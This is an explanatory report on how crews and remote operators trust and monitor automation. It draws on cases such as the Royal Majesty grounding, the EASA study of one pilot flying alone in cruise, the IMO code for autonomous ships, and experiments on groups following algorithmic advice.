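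Two people's misses can be correlated even if neither person influences the other. Suppose half of all events are obvious and nobody misses them, while each person independently misses 62% of the other half. Each person then misses 31% of events overall. Both miss about 38% (0.62²) of the difficult events, which is 19% of all events. That is twice the rate expected if misses were independent across all events (p², or about 9.6%), and it corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.45.

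The formula also assumes that the crew responds whenever one person notices the event. But in the student pairs only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot who noticed something had to say so, and the pilot had to act on it. If q is the chance that both of these things happen, then

P(crew misses) = p² + ρp(1 − p) + (1 − q)(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)

The last term covers events that only the co-pilot notices and that still get no response. If q = 0, the expression reduces to p, and the co-pilot adds nothing. The crew misses 20% of events if misses are independent and q = 0.5, and also if ρ = 0.5 and the co-pilot's warnings always work. So one cannot tell from a crew's error rate whether the co-pilot failed to see a problem or failed to get the pilot to act on it. The pilots of Asiana 214 recalled seeing the low speed but were slow to mention it.

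### Why crew members miss the same things

A shared source of information is the simplest cause of correlated errors. If two officers read the ship's position from one faulty display, both will get the wrong position, however carefully they read the display. The student pairs had accurate gauges, but both members of each pair depended on the same aid to know when to check them.

Another cause is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did when working alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when detecting brief flashes on a screen, a task closer to monitoring instruments.

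Loafing can make a second check worthless even if the two people's misses are independent, because it raises each person's miss rate, p. If a person misses 31% of events when working alone but 56% when working with a partner, both partners miss the same event 0.56² ≈ 31% of the time, which is no better than one person alone. Loafing also raises ρ, the correlation between their misses, if both people relax at the same times, for example during long periods when the autopilot is working well.

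The presence of other people can also improve performance. In 1965 Zajonc proposed that it strengthens whatever response is already dominant. Skitka reasoned that if the dominant response is to watch the instruments, a partner should make people more vigilant. But the students with an aid had missed far more of the unannounced events than those without one, so many of them may have become used to waiting for the aid, and a partner could have strengthened that habit.

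People may also check less because they assume that another person or the automation is checking. Both pilots can assume this at once. In the first student experiment, those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They reported this feeling after the flights, so they may partly have been describing what they had just done. Similarly, Mosier and colleagues report that professional pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

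How much a second person can help with commission errors depends on why people make them. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how often each source was right and usually followed the more reliable one. On average, they did not prefer the computer. Skitka takes this as evidence that people who follow a wrong instruction have generally not checked the other instruments, rather than checked and dismissed them. If so, a partner who does check could catch the error.

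Other research suggests that checking does not always prevent errors. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey in which people who followed wrong advice had looked at the information that contradicted it, though for less time than people who avoided the error. Manzey called this "looking but not seeing".

### Where two pilots look

Jarvis measured where pilots looked in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two British airlines. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and flew busy arrivals at London Heathrow in a full-motion simulator. Each pilot took both roles, with the autopilot on and with it off. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival and had usable data from 32 of the 34 pilots.

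Pilots looked most at two displays. The attitude display shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level, which a pilot needs to know constantly when flying by hand. The navigation display shows the aircraft's position relative to its route. The table gives the average number of seconds pilots spent looking at each.

| Display and pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
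|---|---|---|
| Attitude, pilot flying | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Attitude, pilot monitoring | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Attitude, both pilots added together | 271.3 | 87.6 |
| Navigation, pilot flying | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Navigation, pilot monitoring | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| Navigation, both pilots added together | 54.4 | 102.9 |

When the autopilot was on, the pilot flying spent much less time on the attitude display and more on navigation. The pilot monitoring shifted attention the same way, rather than compensating by watching the attitude display more. With the autopilot on, the time spent on each display did not differ significantly between the two roles. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring.

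Jarvis explains it with a model in which people look more at things that stand out, that they expect to change, and that matter to their task, and less at things that take effort to see. When the autopilot is flying, the attitude display rarely shows anything unexpected, so both pilots learn to look at it less. The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises pilots to monitor their instruments as they would when flying by hand. Jarvis considers this unrealistic because pilots would constantly have to work against what experience has taught them.

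Parallel monitoring may also change how we should read accident reports. A US study from 1994 found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crews. Jarvis points out that investigators infer poor monitoring from what crews failed to notice, without evidence of where the pilots were looking. Both pilots may have been monitoring actively but concentrating on the same things.

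The eye-tracking figures are totals, so they do not show whether both pilots looked at the same display at the same moment or took turns. With the autopilot on, the attitude display went unwatched 77% of the time if the pilots' glances never overlapped, and 87% of the time if they overlapped as much as possible. The automation did not fail during the flights, so the study does not show that parallel monitoring made anyone miss an error.

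Paying less attention to a reliable autopilot may also be reasonable. Mosier and colleagues discuss the argument that people should monitor a machine only as often as its reliability warrants, but they object that this would mean almost no monitoring of modern aircraft automation. For a crew, it is probably more useful to ask whether both pilots need to reduce their attention to the same display.

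### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, according to the NTSB, a loose antenna cable caused its GPS receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the switch, so it kept using the receiver's positions and no longer corrected for wind and current. The ship drifted off its route for more than 33 hours while its displays showed it on course.

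The autopilot had an automatic cross-check that calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This worked as long as the GPS receiver was using satellites. But once the receiver also used dead reckoning, both calculations left out the wind and current, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated and the cross-check was unlikely to detect them.

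#### Four people and one source

The officers' checks had the same weakness. Three officers stood watch on the bridge on 10 June, and each plotted the ship's hourly positions from the GPS. The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out the ship's position from radio stations on land and so did not share the GPS's fault. The navigator told the NTSB he often looked at the Loran-C but plotted only GPS positions. The second officer said he did not use the Loran-C to verify the GPS.

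The chief officer said that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the ship being about 17 miles from its supposed position when it ran aground at about 22:25.

At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for the buoy, although the glare of the setting sun kept him from sighting it visually. When the master telephoned at 19:30, the chief officer said that the ship had passed the buoy and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had not sighted it visually, and the master did not ask. The chief officer also did not tell the second officer, who relieved him at 20:00.

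The master probably took the buoy as independent evidence that the ship was on course. But the chief officer had identified the radar target as the buoy partly because it appeared where the GPS position led him to expect one, so the identification was not an independent check on the GPS.

The master did check on the bridge, contacting or visiting it at least six times between 16:45 and 22:00. On his visits he looked at the positions on the chart and at a map on the radar display. Both relied on the GPS, and that evening they showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track.

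#### The lookouts' reports

The lookouts were watching the sea, so their information did not depend on the GPS. At about 20:30 one of them reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both reported several high red lights on the same side. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. When the master came to the bridge shortly afterwards, nobody told him about the lights. In the second formula, this crew has a low ρ and a q of zero.

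At 21:45 the master telephoned to ask whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. According to the master, the second officer said yes, although the ship must by then have been many miles from the lane the buoy marked.

A shallow-water alarm could have provided another independent warning. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew should have set it to 3 metres below the keel when they sailed from Bermuda, but had left it at 0. At the correct setting, it would have sounded as the ship crossed two other shoals.

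Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The probable cause in the NTSB report on the Royal Majesty explicitly includes the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system, unlike the probable causes in the Asiana and John S. McCain reports. It also includes inadequate training by the cruise line, poor design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

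### Assigning tasks by trust

Crews normally divide their work by rank, training and procedure. Some researchers want software to do it instead, using estimates of how far team members trust each machine. Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, propose a model in which a person's trust in a robot changes when the robot does better or worse than expected:

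new T = T + α × tanh(β × (P − E))

Here T is trust, P is the robot's performance on its last task, and E is the performance the person expected. The constant β controls how sensitive trust is to the difference between P and E. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, one task can change trust by at most α. The software averages everyone's trust in each robot, gives more complex tasks to the robots with higher averages, and gives the others simpler tasks or closer supervision.

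Obi and colleagues compared this model with three older models of trust and with a version that ignored trust. They simulated search-and-rescue teams, running each combination 100 times. With two humans and two robots, teams completed 35% of their tasks both under the new model and when the software ignored trust. With five of each, teams completed 62% under the new model, 63% under the best older model, and 60% under the version that ignored trust. With ten of each, teams did best under the new model and one of the older ones, completing 82%.

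These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 10 percentage points for the larger teams. In the largest teams, the new model's average time was 48.99 seconds against 49.14 for its nearest rival, though Obi and colleagues describe it as significantly faster. They also gave the larger teams more difficult terrain, so any extra benefit from using trust could come from the terrain instead of the team's size. The humans were also simulated, so the study does not show whether people's actual trust ratings would help software assign tasks.

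In real crews, average trust can hide a disagreement about whether a machine works, and over-trust would lead the software to give an unreliable machine more important work. In one version of the model, trust in a robot also decays when people do not interact with it. If a robot that people trust little gets little work, their trust will keep falling, and they will have few chances to see that an engineer has fixed it.

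Choosing a good checker also requires knowing how often two people or machines miss the same errors, as well as how far to trust each one separately. Suppose an officer misses 31% of a navigation system's errors and needs a partner. One candidate also misses 31%, but reads the same display as the officer, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The other misses 40%, but uses a separate source, so the misses are independent. The first pair would miss 20% of the errors and the second pair 0.31 × 0.40 = 12%. Software that ranked the candidates by individual reliability would choose the first, even though that pair would miss more errors.

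## Smaller flight crews and remotely supervised ships

A cockpit with two pilots and one autopilot contains four trust relations by the count used earlier. If one pilot goes to sleep, all four remain, since it would be hard to sleep without trusting both the colleague and the autopilot. But during that time the pilots can't tell each other how the autopilot is behaving, and the one who is awake has nobody to ask why a mode has changed. A ship's crew that moves ashore also keeps its trust relations, but its members know the ship mainly through its sensors and a data link.

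### One pilot awake in cruise

In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot controls an airliner alone during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole trip alone. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, airlines might need fewer extra pilots.

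Airlines already leave one pilot in charge for short periods. Under European guidance on "controlled rest", a pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and should then wait another 20 before taking the controls. The proposed rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the resting pilot would leave the cockpit.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes manufacturers' argument that existing automation can already handle long stretches of cruise with one pilot watching it. The manufacturers would make up for the absent pilot with cockpit systems that reduce workload, sensors that detect an incapacitated pilot, help from the ground, and new procedures and training. They also see cruising with one pilot as a possible step towards single-pilot flight.

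### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the €930,000 project, and the German Aerospace Centre was one of the partners, according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*.

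The researchers first described how two pilots handle routine tasks and emergencies in flight. They then asked, for each one, what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and system failures.

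The study is only indirectly relevant to trust in automation, which was not one of its research topics, but it shows how being left alone with an autopilot can affect a person. In the A320 experiment, pilots rated their workload while alone as comfortable or lower, and reported feeling bored throughout. High fatigue was reported by 80% of the crews while one pilot was alone. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A tired person with little to do may fail to check the automation even if they don't particularly trust it.

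The experiments also tested what happened when the lone pilot needed help. Crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the returning pilot had just woken and partly because they had missed what had happened. The researchers had not given crews a set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, which may have made this worse. Crews still handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. This evidence is limited because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, although for less than three minutes, and because the experiment had few participants.

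In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to. The pilots corrected the mistake after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. The case shows how a rest period can delay a correction, though one case can't establish how often this would happen, and two-pilot crews also choose badly. Pilots who called their colleague back early in the medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited.

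Earlier research suggests that a pilot woken to help a colleague can have sleep inertia for up to 35 minutes, almost a quarter of a 150-minute rest period. Most participants found it hard to follow a rule that barred the newly woken pilot from working for a fixed time, and considered it especially unrealistic when that pilot was the captain. A groggy captain may therefore start making decisions at once, and the colleague who has been watching the automation may defer to the captain, who knows less about what it has been doing.

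Rutten and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two. Their main concerns are cross-checking, sleep inertia and how quickly anyone would notice an incapacitated pilot. Their study does not establish how much less safe such flights would be. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems that would replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems work.

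### Replacing the second pilot's checks

The second pilot performs several checks at once, and manufacturers and researchers have proposed separate replacements for them. The table summarises the main proposals and the problems Rutten and colleagues identify.

| What the second pilot does | Proposed replacement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the other pilot's settings, actions and decisions | Software checks predictable tasks, and the lone pilot rechecks the rest | Software cannot yet check every decision, and people can miss their own mistakes |
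| Notices when the other pilot is ill, asleep or confused | Eye trackers, a regular test of whether the pilot responds, software that spots illogical inputs, visits by cabin crew | No single instrument detects every kind of impairment, and a pilot in cruise may enter nothing for long periods |
| Handles the radio while the other flies | Written messages from air traffic control | The lone pilot still has to fly, navigate and communicate |
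| Shares the work in an emergency | Automatic collision avoidance and emergency descent, with on-screen prompts for other procedures | An automatic manoeuvre may surprise a pilot who has nobody to discuss it with |

A colleague in the next seat can notice a pilot's incapacitation sooner than cabin crew who visit periodically. In a 1971 simulation cited by Rutten and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes and incapacitation were equally likely at any moment, the average wait until the next visit would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long. Someone would then have to wake the other pilot. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these visits.

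These visits and sensors mostly test whether the pilot is conscious and alert, but an alert pilot may still trust the automation when they should not. The Asiana 214 pilots were awake and working when they wrongly believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed, and an eye tracker that checked whether their eyes were open would not have detected the mistake.

Cross-checking can reveal a false belief, but a pilot who rechecks their own work will usually bring the same belief to it. In the formula for two checks given earlier, this is a high correlation, ρ. If a person misses 31% of errors and the correlation between the original check and the recheck is 0.9, the chance of missing an error both times is

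0.31² + 0.9 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.29

Checking twice would then catch only about two more errors in every hundred. The 0.9 is an illustration, since nobody has measured this value for lone pilots.

Software has a similar weakness if it gets its information from the system it is checking. Rutten and colleagues say that the hardest malfunctions to detect are those that trigger no warning and produce plausible values, such as a false position from a spoofed GPS receiver. Detecting them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. The simulator results suggest that, of these, alertness is most likely to decline during two hours alone.

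Two pilots may miss such an error as well, and the student experiments described earlier found no significant benefit from a second person. Letting one pilot sleep could therefore reduce safety less than a simple count of checks suggests. The pilot who slept may also check better after returning, because someone who has not spent two hours growing used to the lone pilot's view of the flight has less reason to share it. Rutten and colleagues suggest that the returning pilot look through the aircraft's status, weather and navigation records before the briefing. Seeing the records first could also help keep the second opinion independent, because a pilot who has already heard that the autopilot has been fine may look less hard for problems.

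### Manufacturers, unions and regulators

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations treated the study as support for its position, calling its members' concerns "real, substantiated, and now supported by science" in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The International Transport Workers' Federation has joined a campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. In *Safety Starts With 2*, it describes smaller cockpit crews as "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that cabin crew, ground staff and controllers would be next.

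The unions are right that a second pilot does more than share the workload, and that the proposed tools do not yet cover everything. Both the unions and the manufacturers have a stake in the outcome, because it affects jobs and aircraft sales. The study found that the safety of reduced crews remains unproven, which has the same practical result as finding them dangerous for a regulator that demands equal safety. But "supported by science" goes a little too far if it means that the study showed reduced crews to be dangerous.

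Manufacturers and unions can both use the evidence on fatigue. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, in which three in four European pilots said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit without meaning to. A manufacturer could argue that these pilots need the long, planned rest that the new operations would give them. A union could reply that a pilot who nods off today usually has a colleague in the next seat. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether the extra opportunities for sleep would leave pilots less tired overall.

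The savings are also uncertain. Assuming that regulators would keep the present limits on pilots' working hours, Rutten and colleagues did not expect an economic benefit, while airlines would have to pay for new systems and training. The commercial case may therefore depend on letting the same two pilots work longer, which would add to the fatigue problem.

In June 2025, EASA paused its work towards allowing reduced crews. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before recommending single-pilot flight on large airliners that now require two pilots. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA wants cockpits to have automatic safety backups and systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and help with security threats before it reconsiders rules for one pilot in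 cruise. The trade publication AFM expected Airbus to continue its own research (*European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025).

The US FAA has since ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series business jets. Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that the change affects about 1,250 aircraft. It took effect on 29 September 2026, according to Htin (2026) in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*. The change applies to older business jets certified for two pilots, so it offers little evidence about whether a new airliner could make up for a sleeping pilot.

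### Ships supervised from shore

Shipping companies can move some or all of a ship's operators to land. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, says the industry is shifting its attention from uncrewed ships to ships that operate autonomously under supervision or with support from shore. Kei is a vice president at ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them.

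The main international rules are in a new code for "maritime autonomous surface ships" from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including those with people on board, but not warships. The technology must add to or replace functions the crew would otherwise perform, so a simple autopilot does not bring a ship under the code.

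IMO plans a phase of gathering experience with the voluntary code before it makes a version compulsory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reported that a working group should start preparing this phase in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, each country decides how to apply the code to ships under its flag.

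The code defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. Operators sit at control stations, where they monitor the ship's condition and surroundings, communicate with other ships and send commands. According to the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), they should hold qualifications at least equal to those international rules require of seafarers, with additional training in remote work. A ship's manning document should specify which jobs people do on board and which they do ashore.

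#### Who is in command

Every ship under the code should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and can intervene. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. The master may work on board or in a remote centre, but should be on board if anyone else is.

Under this last rule, a ship whose master commands from shore should have nobody on board, so nobody could look out of a window and contradict the displays, as the Royal Majesty's lookouts did. The master would have to get that kind of warning from cameras, other sensors or people elsewhere.

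On ships with a crew, the master can stay on board while people at sea and ashore divide the watch under clear lines of authority. But each group may then assume that the other is checking the autonomous system.

#### How many ships one operator watches

The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre should have enough people to handle normal operation, emergencies and system failures without excessive fatigue. A centre that operates several ships needs a separate manning document for each and an overall plan for dividing the watch, which the countries that issued the documents have to approve. If a country has approved a centre's operators to control one ship, it may have to review that approval when the centre adds a second.

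A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each of N ships needs the operator's full attention for a share a of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two need it at once is

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ − N × a × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻¹

The table uses a = 0.05, or 72 minutes a day for each ship. This is an illustration rather than a measured value.

| Ships per operator | Share of time when two or more need attention | Minutes per day |
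|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 10 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 47 |
| 12 | 11.8% | 170 |

Doubling the number of ships from six to twelve more than triples the time when two or more ships need the operator at once. During that time, the operator has to rely on at least one ship's automation, whether or not they trust it.

Real demands also tend to arrive together, because a storm can affect every ship in an area and a software fault can affect every ship with the same system. The code provides some protection by treating an abnormal situation involving more than one ship as an alarm. It also calls for operators to be able to pass alerts from selected ships to another station, and for dedicated operators, including the master, to be able to take control in an emergency until it is over. All of these measures require the centre to have somebody free.

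#### How control passes between ship and shore

Under the code, two locations should never control the same function at once, and the ship should never lose control during a transfer. Displays on board and in the centre should show clearly which location has control. A master who takes over command should first have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship.

These provisions address much of what went wrong on the John S. McCain, although that ship's screens also showed which station had control. In the destroyer's normal mode, a transfer included a step in which the receiving operator accepted control. The code's list of conditions for a safe transfer doesn't include that step, but a country or company could add it.

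The code also doesn't specify how many minutes are enough to understand a situation. A remote operator, unlike a resting pilot, is already awake. But an operator who has been dealing with five other ships may know as little about what the sixth has been doing, and needs to find out both where it is and whether its automation has been working well.

### What maritime experts say about trust

*Designing for trustworthiness, training for trust* (Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft, 2021) analysed discussions about autonomous ships from workshops held in 2018 and 2019. The 59 participants were experts from shipping companies, manufacturers, classification societies, insurers, government and universities, and they discussed safety and cybersecurity, regulation, and skills and training. According to *Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a summary of the paper, nobody asked the experts directly about trust. The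 subject emerged during the analysis, and Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft take this as a sign of how widespread the concern is.

Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft sorted the trust issues into three groups: whether people accept the technology, whether operators trust it during operations, and whether it deserves trust. The answers can differ. For example, a shipping company may accept an autonomous navigation system and install it across its fleet while the operator on watch doubts it, and neither attitude is evidence of how well the system avoids collisions. To calibrate operators' trust, Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft recommend making the reasons for a system's choices visible and training people to judge the system, but they say the industry still needs guidelines for doing this.

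Because the researchers did not ask about trust directly, they are less likely to have prompted the experts to raise the subject. However, they decided afterwards which remarks counted as being about trust. The results show what informed people worried about before the code existed, but not how often operators trust a ship too much or whether trust changes when a crew moves ashore.

Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft say that people who trust a system too little may supervise it excessively. On a single ship, this mainly takes extra effort. It is more serious when an operator in a remote centre has several ships, because watching one closely takes attention from the others and can force the operator to rely on them too much. Suppose an operator with six ships distrusts one of them and spends half the time watching it, while the other five each still need attention 5% of the time. The share of time with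 competing demands rises from 3.3% to 12.4%, slightly more than with twelve ships that the operator trusts normally.

Aviation and shipping offer different kinds of evidence. The European aviation study used simulators to measure pilots' workload, fatigue and response to failures. The workshop analysis is expert opinion, and the code is a set of requirements that countries agreed on. The simulator results suggest that people can't fully meet some of these requirements, such as that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions and that centres should design watches to keep them attentive. The pilots in the A320 simulator were bored and sleepy after much less time than a normal four-hour ship's watch. Remote operators with several ships may be busier and so less bored, but they have less time for each ship.

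Working operations provide the least evidence about trust. Airlines have long used controlled rest, but for much shorter periods than those proposed. The pilots' survey shows that sleepiness is common on real flights, although it relies on what pilots remember and are willing to report. IMO's road map for ships includes several rounds of data collection before the mandatory code. If those data cover only accidents and equipment failures, they will miss the occasions when an operator wrongly trusted a system but no harm resulted.

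### Who can notice misplaced reliance?

A supervisor who relies wrongly on a system usually doesn't know it, so someone or something else has to notice the mistake. The table compares who or what could do this in aviation and shipping.

| Possible observer | Airliner with one pilot awake | Ship supervised from shore |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified colleague | Asleep for most of the period | May be awake in the same centre, but busy with other ships |
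| Other people on board | Cabin crew can see whether the pilot is alert, but are not trained to check the automation | Any crew can compare the displays with the sea; with a shore-based master there should be nobody |
| People elsewhere | The airline's operations staff follow the flight's progress | Traffic services and other ships may see it leave its expected route |
| Software | Can check predictable tasks and warn of known failures | Can warn when a system leaves its design limits |

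The remote centre has an advantage because a colleague can be awake and close by. Under the code, an action taken at one station should be visible at other relevant stations, so a second operator might see that someone has silenced an alert without investigating it. But this only helps if the system has raised an alert. If the navigation system shows a wrong position as if it were correct, as on the Royal Majesty, there may be nothing on any screen to attract a colleague's attention.

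A colleague therefore needs both a different source of information and time to look at it. Under the code, the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it, and an independent function or a person should continuously supervise the system that monitors a ship's stability. The navigation chapter has no matching requirement for independent supervision of the autonomous navigation system, though the code's general rules on risk call for independent layers of protection. A centre could meet the need by having one operator regularly compare each ship's reported position with shore radar or another source that the ship doesn't control.

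Airlines could borrow part of this arrangement. Manufacturers have already proposed help from the ground, and someone there could check the aircraft's modes and route while the second pilot sleeps. That person would be awake but, like a remote operator, would see only what the aircraft transmits. They would also need the authority to question the pilot on duty, and a reason to do so before an alarm sounds.

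## How crews decide together whether to follow a machine

A crew member who suspects the automation is wrong usually can't act alone. Suppose a ship's navigation system recommends a left turn to avoid another vessel. The captain, the officer and the lookout may each have a view about which way to turn, and the crew has to combine their opinions and the machine's advice into one decision.

A crew's decision about whether to follow a machine can have four steps. Each member forms a private judgement, the machine gives its advice, the crew discusses what to do, and they decide by consensus, by majority vote or by leaving the choice to a commander. Crews often take these steps in a different order, and they skip some when they are in a hurry.

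### Who speaks, and when

If the screen recommends a left turn but the officer has already looked out of the window and decided that a right turn is safer, the crew learns that two separate sources disagree. An officer who reads the screen first may just look for reasons to turn left. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Anchoring also makes agreement hard to interpret. If all three crew members favour a left turn after seeing the recommendation, they may each have checked it or merely repeated it.

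People can anchor one another in the same way, especially when they differ in rank. The authority gradient is the difference in standing between members of a crew. When it is steep, juniors tend to wait for the senior person's view and keep quiet if they disagree. When it is very shallow, people speak freely, but they may still be arguing when somebody needs to act. If the captain opens with "the system recommends going left, and I agree", the lookout will find it awkward to object. It takes only a few seconds more for the captain to ask the lookout first, then the officer, and speak last, so that all three give an opinion. One aim of crew resource management, the communication training airlines give their crews, is to get juniors to speak up.

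If a lookout doubts the machine but the captain and the officer trust it, what the lookout has to do depends on how the crew makes its final decision. Under consensus, the lookout can hold up the decision until somebody answers the objection. Under majority vote, the other two can outvote the lookout. If the captain decides, the lookout has to persuade only the captain, but the captain is the hardest person to contradict. On ships, on aircraft and in military units, the person in command mostly decides, while researchers have mostly studied consensus and voting.

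### What a vote does to good and bad advice

Suppose three crew members have to choose between two options. Each person is right 70% of the time alone, and the machine is right 80% of the time. Each person independently follows the machine's advice half the time and their own judgement otherwise. Errors in the three people's own judgements and in the machine's advice are all independent.

When the advice is right, each person is right with probability

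0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

and when it is wrong, with probability

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

One person's overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.75, up from 0.70 without the machine.

Now let the three of them vote. If each is right with probability x, then at least two of the three are right with probability

3x² − 2x³

Voting raises the crew's overall accuracy from 75% to 81%. The crew is right 94% of the time when the machine's advice is right, but when the advice is wrong, voting lowers accuracy from 35% to 28%.

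A majority vote makes a crew more accurate than its individual members if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong. In this example, voting helps against bad advice only if each person adopts the advice less than about 29% of the time. Above that rate, each person is wrong more than half the time when the machine is wrong.

The table compares several ways of deciding.

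| How the crew decides | Accuracy overall | When the advice is right | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without the machine | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three without the machine | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| One person who adopts the advice half the time | 75% | 85% | 35% |
| Majority of three such people | 81% | 94% | 28% |
| Always follow the machine | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge privately first, and overrule the machine only if all three disagree with it | 85% | 97% | 34% |

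The last method uses this information best. When the crew splits two to one, two opposite opinions cancel out and leave one person's judgement, which is right 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the machine. When all three people privately agree, the odds that they are right are about 13 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the machine. The method only works if people commit to a view before they see the machine's advice. It also depends on independent errors, so it works less well if the crew and the machine tend to miss the same things.

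A steep authority gradient can cancel most of the benefit of voting. Suppose the captain votes first, and each of the other two copies that vote half the time. The crew's accuracy falls from 81% to 76%, barely above the captain's own 75%. If the other two always copy the captain, the log would show unanimous votes, but the crew's accuracy would be exactly 75%.

### Groups that saw the advice first

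*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals in an experiment with 326 online workers in the United States. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, an algorithm that several US states have used for this purpose. After practice cases with feedback, they judged six cases and earned a $0.40 bonus for each correct answer.

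Ninety-three people worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Every group started with three members, but 43 finished as pairs because people dropped out or stopped responding. Group members discussed each case by text and had to agree on an answer. Everyone saw the algorithm's prediction together with the profile, so nobody made a private judgement first.

| Measure | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
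| Final answer matched the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted its prediction when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected its prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Final answer was correct | 55% | 58% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Groups relied on the algorithm more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because it was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In 100 such cases, the extra reliance would gain about seven correct answers and lose six or seven.

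Majority voting could produce part of this pattern without any social pressure. Individuals accepted the algorithm's prediction 63% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. If three such people voted independently, and each was equally likely to accept it on every case, they would accept it 69% and 54% of the time. The real groups accepted it 76% and 68% of the time, even though nearly half of them were pairs, where voting would not raise the rate. Something in the discussions must have made groups even more likely to accept the prediction, particularly when it was wrong.

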